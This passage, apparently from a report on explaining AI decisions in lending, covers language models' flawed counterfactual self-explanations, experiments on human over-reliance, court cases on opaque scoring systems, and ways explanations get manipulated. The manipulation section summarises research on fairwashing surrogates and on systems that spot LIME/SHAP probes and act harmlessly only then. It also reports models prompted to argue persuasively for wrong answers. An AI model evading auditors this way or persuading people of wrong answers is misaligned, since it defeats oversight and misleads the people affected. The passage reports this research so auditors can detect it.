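When they weren't asked for a small change, the models mostly proposed changes that worked but were far too large. All of o3's counterfactuals changed its decision, but their average excess distances were 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. In 46% of the cases where it had to make a house expensive enough, it chose the largest house available, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. A similar explanation from a lender would be true but almost no help to the applicant: "We would have approved you with no debts, no missed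 payments and 20 years in your job."

When asked for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, the models usually suggested one that was too small. This is the more harmful mistake, because an applicant might spend months following the advice and still be refused. If our applicant reduced her debts to 40% of income on a model's advice, she would score 25 under the lender's rule and be refused again.

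The researchers looked for simpler causes of the failures. Random variation explained little, at least for Llama 3.3 70B, because 91.4% of the model's failed counterfactuals on the income task failed under all 50 rewordings of the task. Arithmetic didn't always explain the failures either, since the reasoning models picked the nearest of four cases at least 98% of the time. But in 30 samples, DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning never included an explicit attempt to predict the model's own answer to the changed case. Instructing the model to make that prediction raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

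These results are compatible with Mayne and colleagues' later finding that a model's explanations help other language models predict its decisions. Predicting a decision often requires knowing only which facts matter and in which direction, but recommending debt payments of €696 requires knowing almost exactly where refusals end and approvals begin. A model could therefore explain its decisions well enough for others to predict them and still give bad advice.

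Newer work suggests that models can improve. The larger models in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* did better, though they were rewriting short texts rather than recommending steps to anyone. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models on experiments that recorded the effects of editing prompts. Both became much better at predicting whether their answer would change if someone removed a hint. This is encouraging because Mayne and colleagues had argued in 2025 that nothing in normal training rewards this skill. But answering yes or no about a hint is much easier than finding a threshold.

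A lender doesn't need to wait for models to get better at this. A program can find the threshold by resubmitting the applicant's file with lower and lower debt payments, and the language model then only has to put the figure into a letter.

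## Testing whether explanations improve human decisions

The applicant needs an explanation she can act on, but a loan officer needs one that helps him decide whether to follow or overrule the system. Lenders often keep a person in the process to catch the system's mistakes. A good explanation should make those mistakes easier to catch, but it can also make them harder to notice. An officer who reads three precise reasons for a refusal may not open the bank statements, and so may never notice that the applicant pays €600 a month on debts rather than €1,080.

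To find out which happens, the tester has people make decisions under three conditions:

1. alone, with only the file
2. with the file and the AI's answer
3. with the file, the answer and the explanation.

Comparing people who get only the AI's answer with people who get both the answer and the explanation isolates the effect of the explanation. If a study compares only people who work alone with people who get both, any improvement may come from the answer.

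The test has to include cases where the AI is wrong, and the tester has to know which ones they are. Knowing this is difficult for loans, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. The tester can instead count a decision as right if it matches the result of applying the lender's own rule to verified figures. By that standard, refusing the applicant who really pays €600 is an error, because her true score is 40.

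### How average accuracy can hide missed errors

The opposite of over-reliance, or following wrong advice, is under-reliance, which means rejecting advice that is right. Joint accuracy is the share of decisions that the person and the system get right together. For a choice between approving and refusing,

joint accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × d

where p is the share of cases the system gets right, a is the share of right advice that people follow, and d is the share of wrong advice that they reject.

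Suppose loan officers decide 100 files, and the system is right about 80 of them. These results are invented:

| | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 60 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Under-reliance | 25% | 10% |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 70% |
| Joint accuracy | 70% | 78% |

Average accuracy rises by eight points, so an evaluator who reported only the average would recommend the explanation. But the officers now catch six of the system's 20 errors instead of ten, so the explanation has made them worse at their job if the lender employs them to catch errors.

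The average also depends on how often the system is wrong in the test. If it were right in only half the cases and the officers behaved the same way, joint accuracy would be 62.5% without the explanation and 60% with it. The average therefore hides over-reliance when the system is accurate, so the tester should always report the results for right and wrong advice separately.

In this example, the system alone would score 80%, higher than the officers scored in either condition. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and a system together do better than either would alone. Few lenders check for this. Without it, they need a reason other than average accuracy to have a person review every file, such as the applicant's legal right to human review.

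### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people at all

An experiment with loan officers is expensive, so testers look for cheaper substitutes. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted evaluations of explanations into three levels, as Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*. The levels become cheaper and less specific to the real use:

| Level | Who does what | Loan example |
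|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users do the real task | Loan officers decide past applications |
| Human-grounded | People do a simplified task | Members of the public predict what the system will decide |
| Functionally grounded | No people; a formula stands in for them | Software counts the factors in each letter |

The cheaper levels are useful only if their results predict what happens in the real task. Buçinca and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, using decisions about the nutritional content of meals. How well explanations worked when people had to guess the AI's answer did not predict how well they worked when people had to make the decision themselves. People's trust and preferences did not reliably predict their performance either.

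This makes sense because predicting a system's answer is a different skill from noticing that the answer is wrong. A reader of the lender's good letter can predict that an applicant with €696 of debt payments would get the loan without asking whether the €1,080 figure is true. Liao and colleagues add that prediction tasks can't show whether an explanation conveys how uncertain the system is, which people need to know when deciding whether to rely on it. They suggest asking readers directly whether a given answer is uncertain. The comprehension quiz and the prediction test are useful for finding bad explanations, but an explanation that passes both may still make loan officers less careful.

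### Experiments before language models

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which about 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some people saw how the model calculated its price, and others saw only the price. The model used either two facts about the apartment or eight. People who could see the workings of the two-fact model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also less able to correct its large mistakes, such as on an apartment with an unusual combination of rooms. The researchers suspected information overload. If so, showing people more of a model's workings can distract them from details that should make them doubt its estimate.

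In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) used an AI that was about as accurate as the people it advised. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive and answered questions from a law school entrance test. They did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

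Both teams studied explanations such as model weights and highlighted words, whereas language models write fluent arguments. People might find these arguments easier to check, or they might just be more easily persuaded by them.

### Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, chose a wrong answer to each of 500 common-sense questions that was only slightly worse than the right one. They told language models to argue for the wrong answer, and three people rated how convincing that answer was, on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after reading the argument. The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's arguments, but only from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's. All three increases were statistically significant, though the last two are too small to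 matter much. The raters did not do the same for right answers, so the experiment shows that the arguments persuaded people, but not that they made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings with and without arguments. They collected 3,000 ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, of how plausible an answer was, using 100 common-sense questions from two collections. Each rater saw an argument for the answer, an argument against it, or both. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study.

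| Average rating | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collection, no argument | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 |
| First collection, argument for | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| First collection, both arguments | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |
| Second collection, no argument | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| Second collection, argument for | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Second collection, both arguments | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

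Arguments in favour of an answer made people find wrong answers more plausible but right answers less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that people take an argument for something obvious as a sign that it is less obvious than it seemed. When language models rated the same answers, the arguments raised their ratings of right answers, which is one reason not to use models in place of people in this kind of test.

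Both experiments measured opinions about an answer. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested a situation closer to getting advice from an AI. It showed 205 people 40 exam questions each, along with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. People rated how much they trusted each answer from 1 to 7, and said what they based their rating on.

In about 65% of cases, people said they had relied on the explanation. In those cases, their average trust was 4.59 when the answer was right and 4.53 when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When people relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 5.76 and 4.47. Trust in wrong answers was about a point higher for hard questions than for easy ones. The most persuasive explanations resembled expert writing, while flattery and displays of empathy were generally less persuasive.

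The comparison between people's reasons isn't a controlled experiment, because people weren't assigned a reason and probably relied on their own knowledge for the questions they found easy. Fan and colleagues also removed the least trustworthy explanations before the study began, so ordinary explanations of wrong answers may be less persuasive than the ones they tested. And a trust rating of 4.5 doesn't show what someone would decide. Still, a lender should worry if readers trust right and wrong answers equally.

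### Five ways of presenting an AI's answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked for a decision. They gave people with a high-school education difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, so that participants could follow an explanation but would struggle to solve the problem. Each person judged whether the AI's answer was correct for eight problems, and the AI was wrong on four of them. The 125 participants were divided equally among five groups:

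| What people saw with the problem | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and the model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and a summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

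The argument in favour of the answer had the same effect as the explanation in the loan example. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 58.3%, but people also accepted more of the wrong answers. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer.

Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance alone could produce differences of up to about 14 points in how often groups accepted them. All the observed differences are smaller than that. The evidence that explanations made people accept more right answers is somewhat stronger, at least for the full reasoning and the one-sided argument.

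The result also depends on the measure. Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was highest in the answer-only group (47.3%) and lower in the group with one-sided arguments (43.9%), although the researchers write that such arguments increased false trust. Their claim fits a different measure, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, which rose from 54.2% to 58.0%. The two measures can move in opposite directions because people who accept more wrong answers may also accept many more right ones, so that wrong answers make up a smaller share of those they accept.

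The best kind of explanation also depends on how accurate the AI is. If the AI were right 80% of the time and people still accepted answers at the same rates, those who saw one-sided arguments would score 67.6% and those who saw both sides 64.8%. One-sided arguments would lead to higher scores once the AI was right more than about 64% of the time. A lender with an accurate system might therefore choose one-sided arguments for their higher average score, even though they let more errors through. Whether that is a good choice depends on how much harm a missed error does, and someone wrongly refused a loan would probably judge that harm differently from the lender.

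Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. One-sided arguments got the highest share of positive ratings (83.0%), although a different model had written them without access to how the first model had worked. The actual reasoning text got the lowest (56.5%). When people found that text helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. These results illustrate why Buçinca and colleagues distrusted preferences, since a tester who picked the highest-rated explanation would have picked the one with which people accepted the most wrong answers.

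### Experiments in which explanations helped

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people choose whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Over-reliance varied with the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the AI's route easy to check.

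This is better news for lenders than the earlier results, because it means over-reliance isn't a fixed human weakness. An officer with two minutes per file and no penalty for missing an error has little reason to check anything. The lender can change both conditions without altering the explanation. But mazes are unusually easy to check, because anyone can trace a route and see whether it hits a wall.

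The most recent favourable result comes from *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which tested a language model's explanations on 20 volunteers with basic mathematical knowledge but no knowledge of the subject. They had to work out how much one member of an online community trusts another, given a network of trust ratings between members. Each volunteer answered 12 questions twice, once with an explanation and once without. With explanations, their accuracy increased by 28.97% and their confidence by 24.73%.

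The improvement is large, but its exact size is unclear. If people got 50% right without explanations, an increase of 28.97% could mean a rise to about 64% or, if the figure is in percentage points, to 79%. Each question appeared twice, so some people may have remembered it or had more time to think. The researchers hid the model's final answer so that people would read the explanation carefully. This was sensible, but it meant that nobody had to decide whether to accept the AI's advice. No group saw only the answer, so the explanations may have helped mainly by pointing towards it.

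The result also doesn't separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones. In the main experiments on the same network, the three models that wrote the explanations were right only about two-thirds of the time, so some of the 12 questions may well have come with reasoning towards a wrong answer. If confidence rose equally on those questions, part of the 24.73% would be misplaced confidence. The study is reasonable evidence that explanations can help beginners with an unfamiliar task, but it can't show whether they help people catch an AI's mistakes.

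### Can the person check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) offers a simple theory of these mixed results. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a person decide well only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Describing how the AI reasoned is not enough, and in many tasks the answer is hard to verify whatever the explanation.

The maze studies fit this theory well, and so does a result by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), which Palod and colleagues summarise. Explanations by language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. Sources, which people can look up, reduced their reliance on wrong answers. So did visible inconsistencies in an explanation, presumably because people could spot them without knowing the answer.

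Palod and colleagues provide a more direct test, because their participants said before seeing each answer whether they could solve the problem. The table gives the accuracy of the participants' judgements.

| What people saw | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it with more time" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Full reasoning | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
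| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who already knew the answer gained nothing from any explanation. The biggest gain, nearly 17 points, was among people who might have solved the problem with more time and who were shown both sides. Fok and Weld's theory predicts this, because those people could check an argument but still needed one. The theory doesn't explain the last column as well, where people who couldn't solve the problem also gained 10 to 12 points from three of the four explanations. They may have noticed muddled reasoning even though they couldn't verify the answer. But these groups are smaller still, and even the best of them was right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

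Seeing arguments for both sides seems to have hurt people who knew the answer. Their accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 80.0% for the answer-only group. Palta and colleagues found something similar with common-sense questions, where seeing both arguments narrowed the gap between right and wrong answers. Presenting both sides may therefore suit a trainee better than an experienced loan officer, who could start to doubt a sound judgement.

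The common-sense questions also show that being able to check an answer isn't enough. Nearly everyone can judge such answers without help, yet fluent arguments still shifted people's ratings. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of effort and reward explains this, because people may not bother to check even when they could. On this evidence, Fok and Weld are mostly right about when explanations can help, but a tester still has to find out whether people actually check.

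The good letter lets a loan officer compare €1,080 with the bank statements, which takes a minute and may reveal a mistake. No explanation lets him verify that an applicant will repay, because that depends on the future. A lender can reasonably expect explanations to help officers find wrong figures and misapplied rules, but not to help them predict who will default.

### A study for a small budget

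A useful study needn't cost much. Palod and colleagues paid each of their 125 participants $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement, which came to at most $625 before recruitment fees. They expected each session to take about 20 minutes. The bonus matters because people may otherwise accept or reject answers without reading anything.

If the readers are the lender's own staff, 12 loan officers and 24 closed files are enough for a first test:

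1. Choose files for which the tester can establish the right decision, and make the system's advice wrong in 12 of them. People should know that the system makes mistakes, but not how often.
2. In six of those 12, use an explanation that exposes the error, such as a wrong debt figure that the bank statements contradict. In the other six, use one that hides it, such as a letter about debts when the system really refused the loan because of the holiday.
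3. Give each officer eight files alone, eight with the answer, and eight with the answer and explanation. Each set of eight should contain four with wrong advice.
4. Rotate the files among the officers, so that every file appears in all three conditions but no officer sees the same file twice.
5. Record the decision, the officer's confidence and the time taken.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also recommend measuring workload and whether people's confidence matches their accuracy. A short question after each set of files can measure workload. If the budget allows only two conditions, the tester should keep the answer alone and the answer with its explanation, because comparing them shows what the explanation adds. If there is money for another group, the tester could give it empty explanations, as Shymanski and colleagues did, to learn whether officers respond to an explanation's content or just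 to its presence.

The tester should choose the main measure before seeing any results. When Shymanski and colleagues compared useful explanations with none, the difference in bonus pay was statistically significant (p = 0.036) but the difference in average error was not, although both were calculated from the same answers. If a lender relies on officers to catch mistakes, the main measure should be the share of wrong advice they reject. The tester should also limit how far that share may fall, even if average accuracy rises.

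Twelve officers would make 48 decisions on wrong advice in each condition. Suppose they reject 28 of the 48 wrong answers when they see only the answer, and 17 when they also see the explanation. The rejection rate drops by 23 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 3 to 42, so the explanation is probably doing harm and the lender should change it before using it. If the numbers were 24 and 20, the study couldn't distinguish harm from chance. The tester needs about 400 decisions on wrong advice in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of ten points. That could be 100 people with four such files each, but the tester would need more if people who get one file wrong tend to get others wrong too.

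Most lenders can't spare 100 loan officers. They can recruit members of the public for the larger study, using a simplified task instead of the real one, and then run a smaller study with their officers to check whether the main result holds. Even the smaller study produces a list of the errors that officers missed, with the explanation each of them had read, which ratings of the letters can't provide. The tester can go through that list with the officers and ask what would have made them open the bank statements.

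## How poor explanations weaken validation, audits and appeals

Developers rely on explanations when deciding whether to release a system, as do auditors checking it and people appealing against its decisions. An error that all of them miss can affect every later applicant, while one missed by a loan officer harms only the applicant in that case. Court records from the United States and Austria show how such errors go unnoticed, and how much of the harm had causes other than poor explanations.

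### A fault that validation misses

Validation means checking, before release and during use, that a system does what its owner intends. Suppose our lender replaces its scoring rule with a model that has learned to mark down applicants born abroad, and every refusal letter gives "your overall financial profile" as the reason. A developer reads 50 letters, sees no mention of birthplace and approves the model. But the phrase would fit any refusal, so the letters are no evidence that the model ignores birthplace. An explanation as specific as the Finnish man's, which listed his sex and mother tongue, would have alerted the developer.

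The Idaho case *K.W. v. Armstrong* shows what can go wrong when nobody tests a system properly. The state's health department used software to set yearly care budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor recorded each person's needs on a form, and the software adjusted a fixed starting sum for each answer. For one participant, it took $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, among other changes.

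The US District Court for the District of Idaho found in its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) that the data behind these amounts were poor. The department began with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the others had an ID number that matched nothing in its systems, and one showed a budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733 records. The court put the loss at 66%, apparently counting from the records left after the first cut, but it was 79% of the original 3,512. The department argued that the remaining sample was still statistically significant, but the judge thought that so many known errors suggested there were also unknown ones.

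The department estimated that the software gave up to 15% of participants too little, yet it never checked how many budgets were too low. When its staff still reconsidered budgets by hand, 62% of those budgets went up. This was a strong reason to test the software, although 62% is not the overall error rate. People probably asked for reconsideration because their budgets looked too low.

The department had the formula and the data but didn't test them, so poor explanations did not cause this failure. A better explanation of one budget wouldn't have exposed the bad records, since it could accurately report a deduction of $3,190.68 without revealing where that figure came from. The poor explanations caused harm later, when participants tried to challenge their budgets.

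### Scores that nobody could audit

An auditor has to compare reasons across cases and check them against records. If the lender's letters refer to "affordability", "existing commitments" and "financial pressure", the auditor can't tell whether these are three factors or one, so she can't count how often debts led to a refusal. Even if the wording is consistent, she can't check the reasons if the lender no longer has the figures behind them.

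The Houston school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical system owned by the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the state average. SAS divided the result by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, and a teacher who scored below −2 fell into the lowest of five bands. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and reported that 20% to 25% of them left each year.

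According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, teachers received an overview of the method, a guide to reading their reports, and a list of their students with the share of teaching credited to them. They couldn't use these to recalculate a score, which also depended on the results of other teachers' students. SAS kept its program secret even from the district, which admitted that it neither audited the scores nor paid anyone else to. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores either, although he had much more access to the code than any teacher.

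Correcting a score was almost as difficult as checking it. The district told teachers that fixing one person's data would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. Small errors could matter because a score of −2.01 put a teacher in a lower band than −1.99, although the expert saw no meaningful difference between the two scores.

The judge refused to dismiss the claim that teachers had been denied a fair procedure, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He rejected the teachers' claims that the system was irrational, too vague and a breach of equal protection. He also distinguished between whether SAS had calculated a score correctly and whether the score measured good teaching. A completely open system could still be a bad measure of teaching. Secrecy prevented teachers from checking the calculation, but the judge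 did not find that any particular score was wrong.

The two sides settled before trial. According to the union's press release, which Ravitch (2017) reproduced in *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers couldn't independently test or challenge them. The American Federation of Teachers claimed this ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

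### Appeals without a fact to dispute

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on Edwards and Veale, argues that even an accurate attribution isn't a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object to the decision. The Idaho notices are an example. Participants received copies of the needs form and the calculation, but not the reason their budget was lower than the previous year's. In an earlier ruling, quoted in the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance*, the judge complained that participants learned only that "several factors may have affected their individual budget". The ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties organisation, represents the participants.

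These notices would fail the contrast test. Suppose a man's budget falls from $30,000 to $26,000 because an assessor thinks he can now dress himself. The calculation of his budget lists dressing among dozens of other needs. To show that the assessor is wrong, he needs to know that the answer about dressing changed and what she based it on. Courthouse News reported in 2015 that a federal appeals court required reasons detailed enough for people to "prepare a responsive defense".

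The department's third attempt at a notice still had a gap because an assessor could tick a box to confirm that she had "observed or verified" a change without stating which person or document she had relied on. The judge suggested separate boxes for observing and verifying, with a compulsory explanation if the assessor ticked "verified".

Even a perfect notice would not have made the appeals fair. They often depended on whether someone needed a bigger budget for "health and safety", which no written rule defined. The department gave no reasons when it rejected an appeal at the first stage. It also barred the assessment booklet from hearings, citing the publisher's copyright and need for confidentiality, so participants couldn't prove that an assessor had scored them wrongly. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator to help them. The judge ordered the department to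 produce plans for addressing these problems and for testing the software regularly. The ACLU of Idaho reports in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state still hasn't introduced a fair system, and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the process. The ACLU is not a neutral judge of fairness, but the appointment confirms that progress was slow.

CK, the Austrian customer who was refused a €10 phone contract, had no unfavourable fact to dispute because the information she received described her credit standing as very good. She took the matter to the data protection authority, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). SmarterArticles reports that an Austrian court then found, in a decision that became final, that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had not given her the required information.

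CK won, but she still didn't get an adequate explanation. The City Council of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the decision, and Inventa, an intellectual property firm, notes that the company had provided only limited explanations and invoked trade secrets. CK took the council to the Vienna Administrative Court, which referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union in February 2022. That court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The missing explanation led to years of litigation, but the proceedings didn't establish that refusing CK the contract was wrong, or that she would have got it if the company had explained the refusal properly.

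The ruling may make later disputes shorter. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining automated decision-making* that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information, though an order to explain a credit score doesn't change the score. Rijo doesn't name the agency, so it's unclear whether this was the end of CK's own case.

The €825 million fine against Uber is a weak example of the harm done by poor explanations. Rijo links it to automated decisions made without human involvement, and a company can break the rule against such decisions even if it explains every one well.

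### Evidence split between firms

Houston's school district couldn't explain its teachers' scores because another company had the program. A lender that builds its system on someone else's language model may face the same difficulty. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the lender owes the applicant an explanation, but it may not have the evidence it needs to give one. For a refused loan, the evidence might be divided like this:

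| Evidence | Likely holder |
|---|---|
| Application, decision and letter | Lender |
| Credit history and credit score | Credit agency |
| Instructions to the model, retrieved policy documents, pass mark | Lender or its software supplier |
| Model version and record of updates | Model provider |

According to Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, instructions, retrieved documents or thresholds behind a particular result. Providers also update or replace their models, so by the time our applicant appeals, the lender may no longer have access to the version it used to refuse her.

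In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it, in Rijo's summary. A credit agency, which has the evidence behind the score, therefore can't always leave the explaining to the lender. It is much less clear that this reasoning would apply to the provider of a general-purpose language model, since the lender writes the instructions and chooses the pass mark.

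A lender should therefore agree on access to evidence with the provider before it signs a contract. It needs a version number with every result, notice of updates, access to old versions for as long as applicants can appeal, and permission for its auditors to see all of these. If the provider refuses, the lender may be unable to explain why it turned an applicant down, and it should know this before it rejects anyone.

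### Explanations from the party under audit

An auditor can't rely on explanations chosen by the company she is auditing, even if each one is true. Most refused applicants would have been accepted if any one of many facts had been different. A lender could tell every applicant about their debts and never mention that some applicants would have got the loan if they had been born in the country. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call this danger "explanation hacking", a term from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh.

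A company can also offer a misleading summary of its whole system by using a surrogate, a simple, readable model that imitates a complicated one. Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that a company could search for a surrogate that closely imitates an unfair system but looks fair. Suppose a lender secretly takes ten points off the scores of applicants born abroad. Of 100 applicants, 20 were born abroad, and four of them are refused because of the deduction. A surrogate without the deduction would still match 96 of the 100 decisions, so it would seem to be a faithful summary of the system.

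In response, *Washing the Unwashable* (Shamsabadi et al., 2022) proposed detecting such surrogates by measuring the agreement separately for each group. In this example, it is 100% for applicants born in the country and only 80% for those born abroad. To make that comparison, the auditor still needs the real decisions as well as the company's explanation.

Calculated attributions can be manipulated too. LIME and some versions of SHAP rely on altered copies of a file, which often look unlike real applications. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues (2020) built systems that applied a harmless rule when they recognised these copies but discriminated against real people, so the attributions described the harmless rule. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) proposed methods to detect and counter this in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*. Such defences make manipulation harder,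 but an auditor can't assume they will catch every new form of it.

Someone who receives a single explanation from a remote service is in an even weaker position. *Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2020) compares this person to someone turned away from a nightclub. The bouncer can always invent a dress code that excludes that guest. Exposing the lie requires finding another guest who got in wearing the same clothes, and the paper shows that such contradictions can be difficult to find from outside. An auditor who collects letters from many applicants has a better chance of finding one than any single applicant does. She should also choose the cases herself, from decisions recorded before the lender knew about the audit.

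### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Even an honest explanation may not help someone prove that a decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that popular explanation methods reveal at most an error somewhere near the person's case.

In their account, a lender wants to approve a loan if the probability p(x) that an applicant with data x will repay is above a threshold τ. In practice, it has only an estimate of p(x) based on its records, and both the estimate and the records may be wrong. A decision is mistaken in their sense if the estimate and the true probability fall on opposite sides of τ.

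The researchers consider what an applicant could conclude from three kinds of explanation, assuming that her own ideas about lending are correct:

- A counterfactual shows her that the lender would have approved an almost identical file. If similar people deserve the same result, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval.
- LIME shows that asking for a bigger loan would have improved her chances. If that makes no sense, the model's estimates are wrong somewhere nearby, but her refusal may still be right. For instance, the model may put her chance of repaying at 40% when it is really 45%, and the lender requires 60%.
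- Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the result rarely changes, may show that the model refuses nearly everyone with a feature she considers a good reason for approval. Again, the mistake could be in someone else's case.

Her ideas may also be wrong. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old can be alike in every other respect, but only the 18-year-old can legally sign a loan agreement.

The argument is sound for these methods, but it doesn't cover everything an explanation can contain. The lender's good letter would show our applicant that the lender had used €1,080 of debt payments instead of €600. Freiesleben and colleagues themselves count incorrect data as strong evidence if correcting it would change the result, as it would here. Even the counterfactual about €696 would alert her to the error, since her actual payments are already lower. But Huang and Grote point out that a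 counterfactual exposes a wrong record only if it concerns the incorrect entry. "With no missed payments, we would have approved the loan" would not have helped her. They conclude that it is easier to show people their records and ask whether the records are correct.

Discrimination is another exception. A job applicant who learns that she would have got an interview if she had been white has strong grounds for complaint, even if the system's prediction about her was accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside. Huang and Grote include them and also set a lower standard of proof, under which information only needs to show a serious possibility of error to start a review.

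Counterfactual explanations can reveal discrimination only if someone asks about the right combination of characteristics. Huang and Grote describe a system in which being white would not have helped an applicant, nor would being a man, but being a white man would. Checking every combination of three such characteristics takes seven counterfactuals, and checking five takes 31. They therefore suggest letting people put their own "what if" questions to the system, with a case worker's help. They would limit the number of questions because too many answers could reveal the model or other people's data.

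Freiesleben and colleagues recommend two further kinds of evidence. One is information the system never considered, such as hospital records showing why our applicant missed two payments. They prove that, on average, extra information can't increase the number of mistakes if the predictions make the best possible use of it. Real models don't use information that well, and if the form has no space for hospital records, the model can't use them at all, so a person has to weigh them.

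The other is disagreement among equally good models. A developer could have made different arbitrary choices in training and ended up with a different model that performed just as well. The researchers calculate

θ = the smaller of two shares: models that approve her and models that refuse her

If seven of 20 such models approve our applicant and 13 refuse her, θ is 35%. Whichever decision is correct, at least seven models are wrong about her, so Freiesleben and colleagues treat θ as the minimum probability of a mistaken decision.

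That probability applies to a model picked at random, before anyone knows its decision. The applicant already knows that hers refused the application. If refusal is correct, the seven approving models are wrong and all 13 refusals are right, including hers. The disagreement shows that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of model, so a person has good reason to review the file, but it doesn't show that the refusal was a mistake.

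### Testing outcomes instead

If explanations are so easy to choose, manipulate or misread, an auditor might do better to ignore them and test the system's results. With access to the data and the model, she can compare error rates between groups, recalculate scores from the records, and change one input at a time. Documents and sworn testimony, not notices to participants, revealed the Idaho department's bad records. Houston's teachers needed the data and the program more than better descriptions of the method. Huang and Grote discuss some critics of the right to an explanation who would have independent institutions establish that a system is safe, as they do for medicines.

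An auditor can check for forbidden inputs by changing the birthplace in 1,000 files and rerunning them. This tests directly whether birthplace affects the decisions, so she doesn't have to rely on the explanations in decision letters. But she has to choose her measures carefully, because averages can hide serious errors. Idaho's department defended its software by showing that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. The judge replied that this did not help the hundreds of participants whose budgets were too small.

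Equal results for two groups can be just as misleading. Suppose a lender approves 300 of 500 applicants born in the country and 300 of 500 born abroad. It could still have refused 20 people in each group whom it would have approved with a different birthplace. Those 40 people have a valid complaint, and rerunning each application with only the birthplace changed would identify them.

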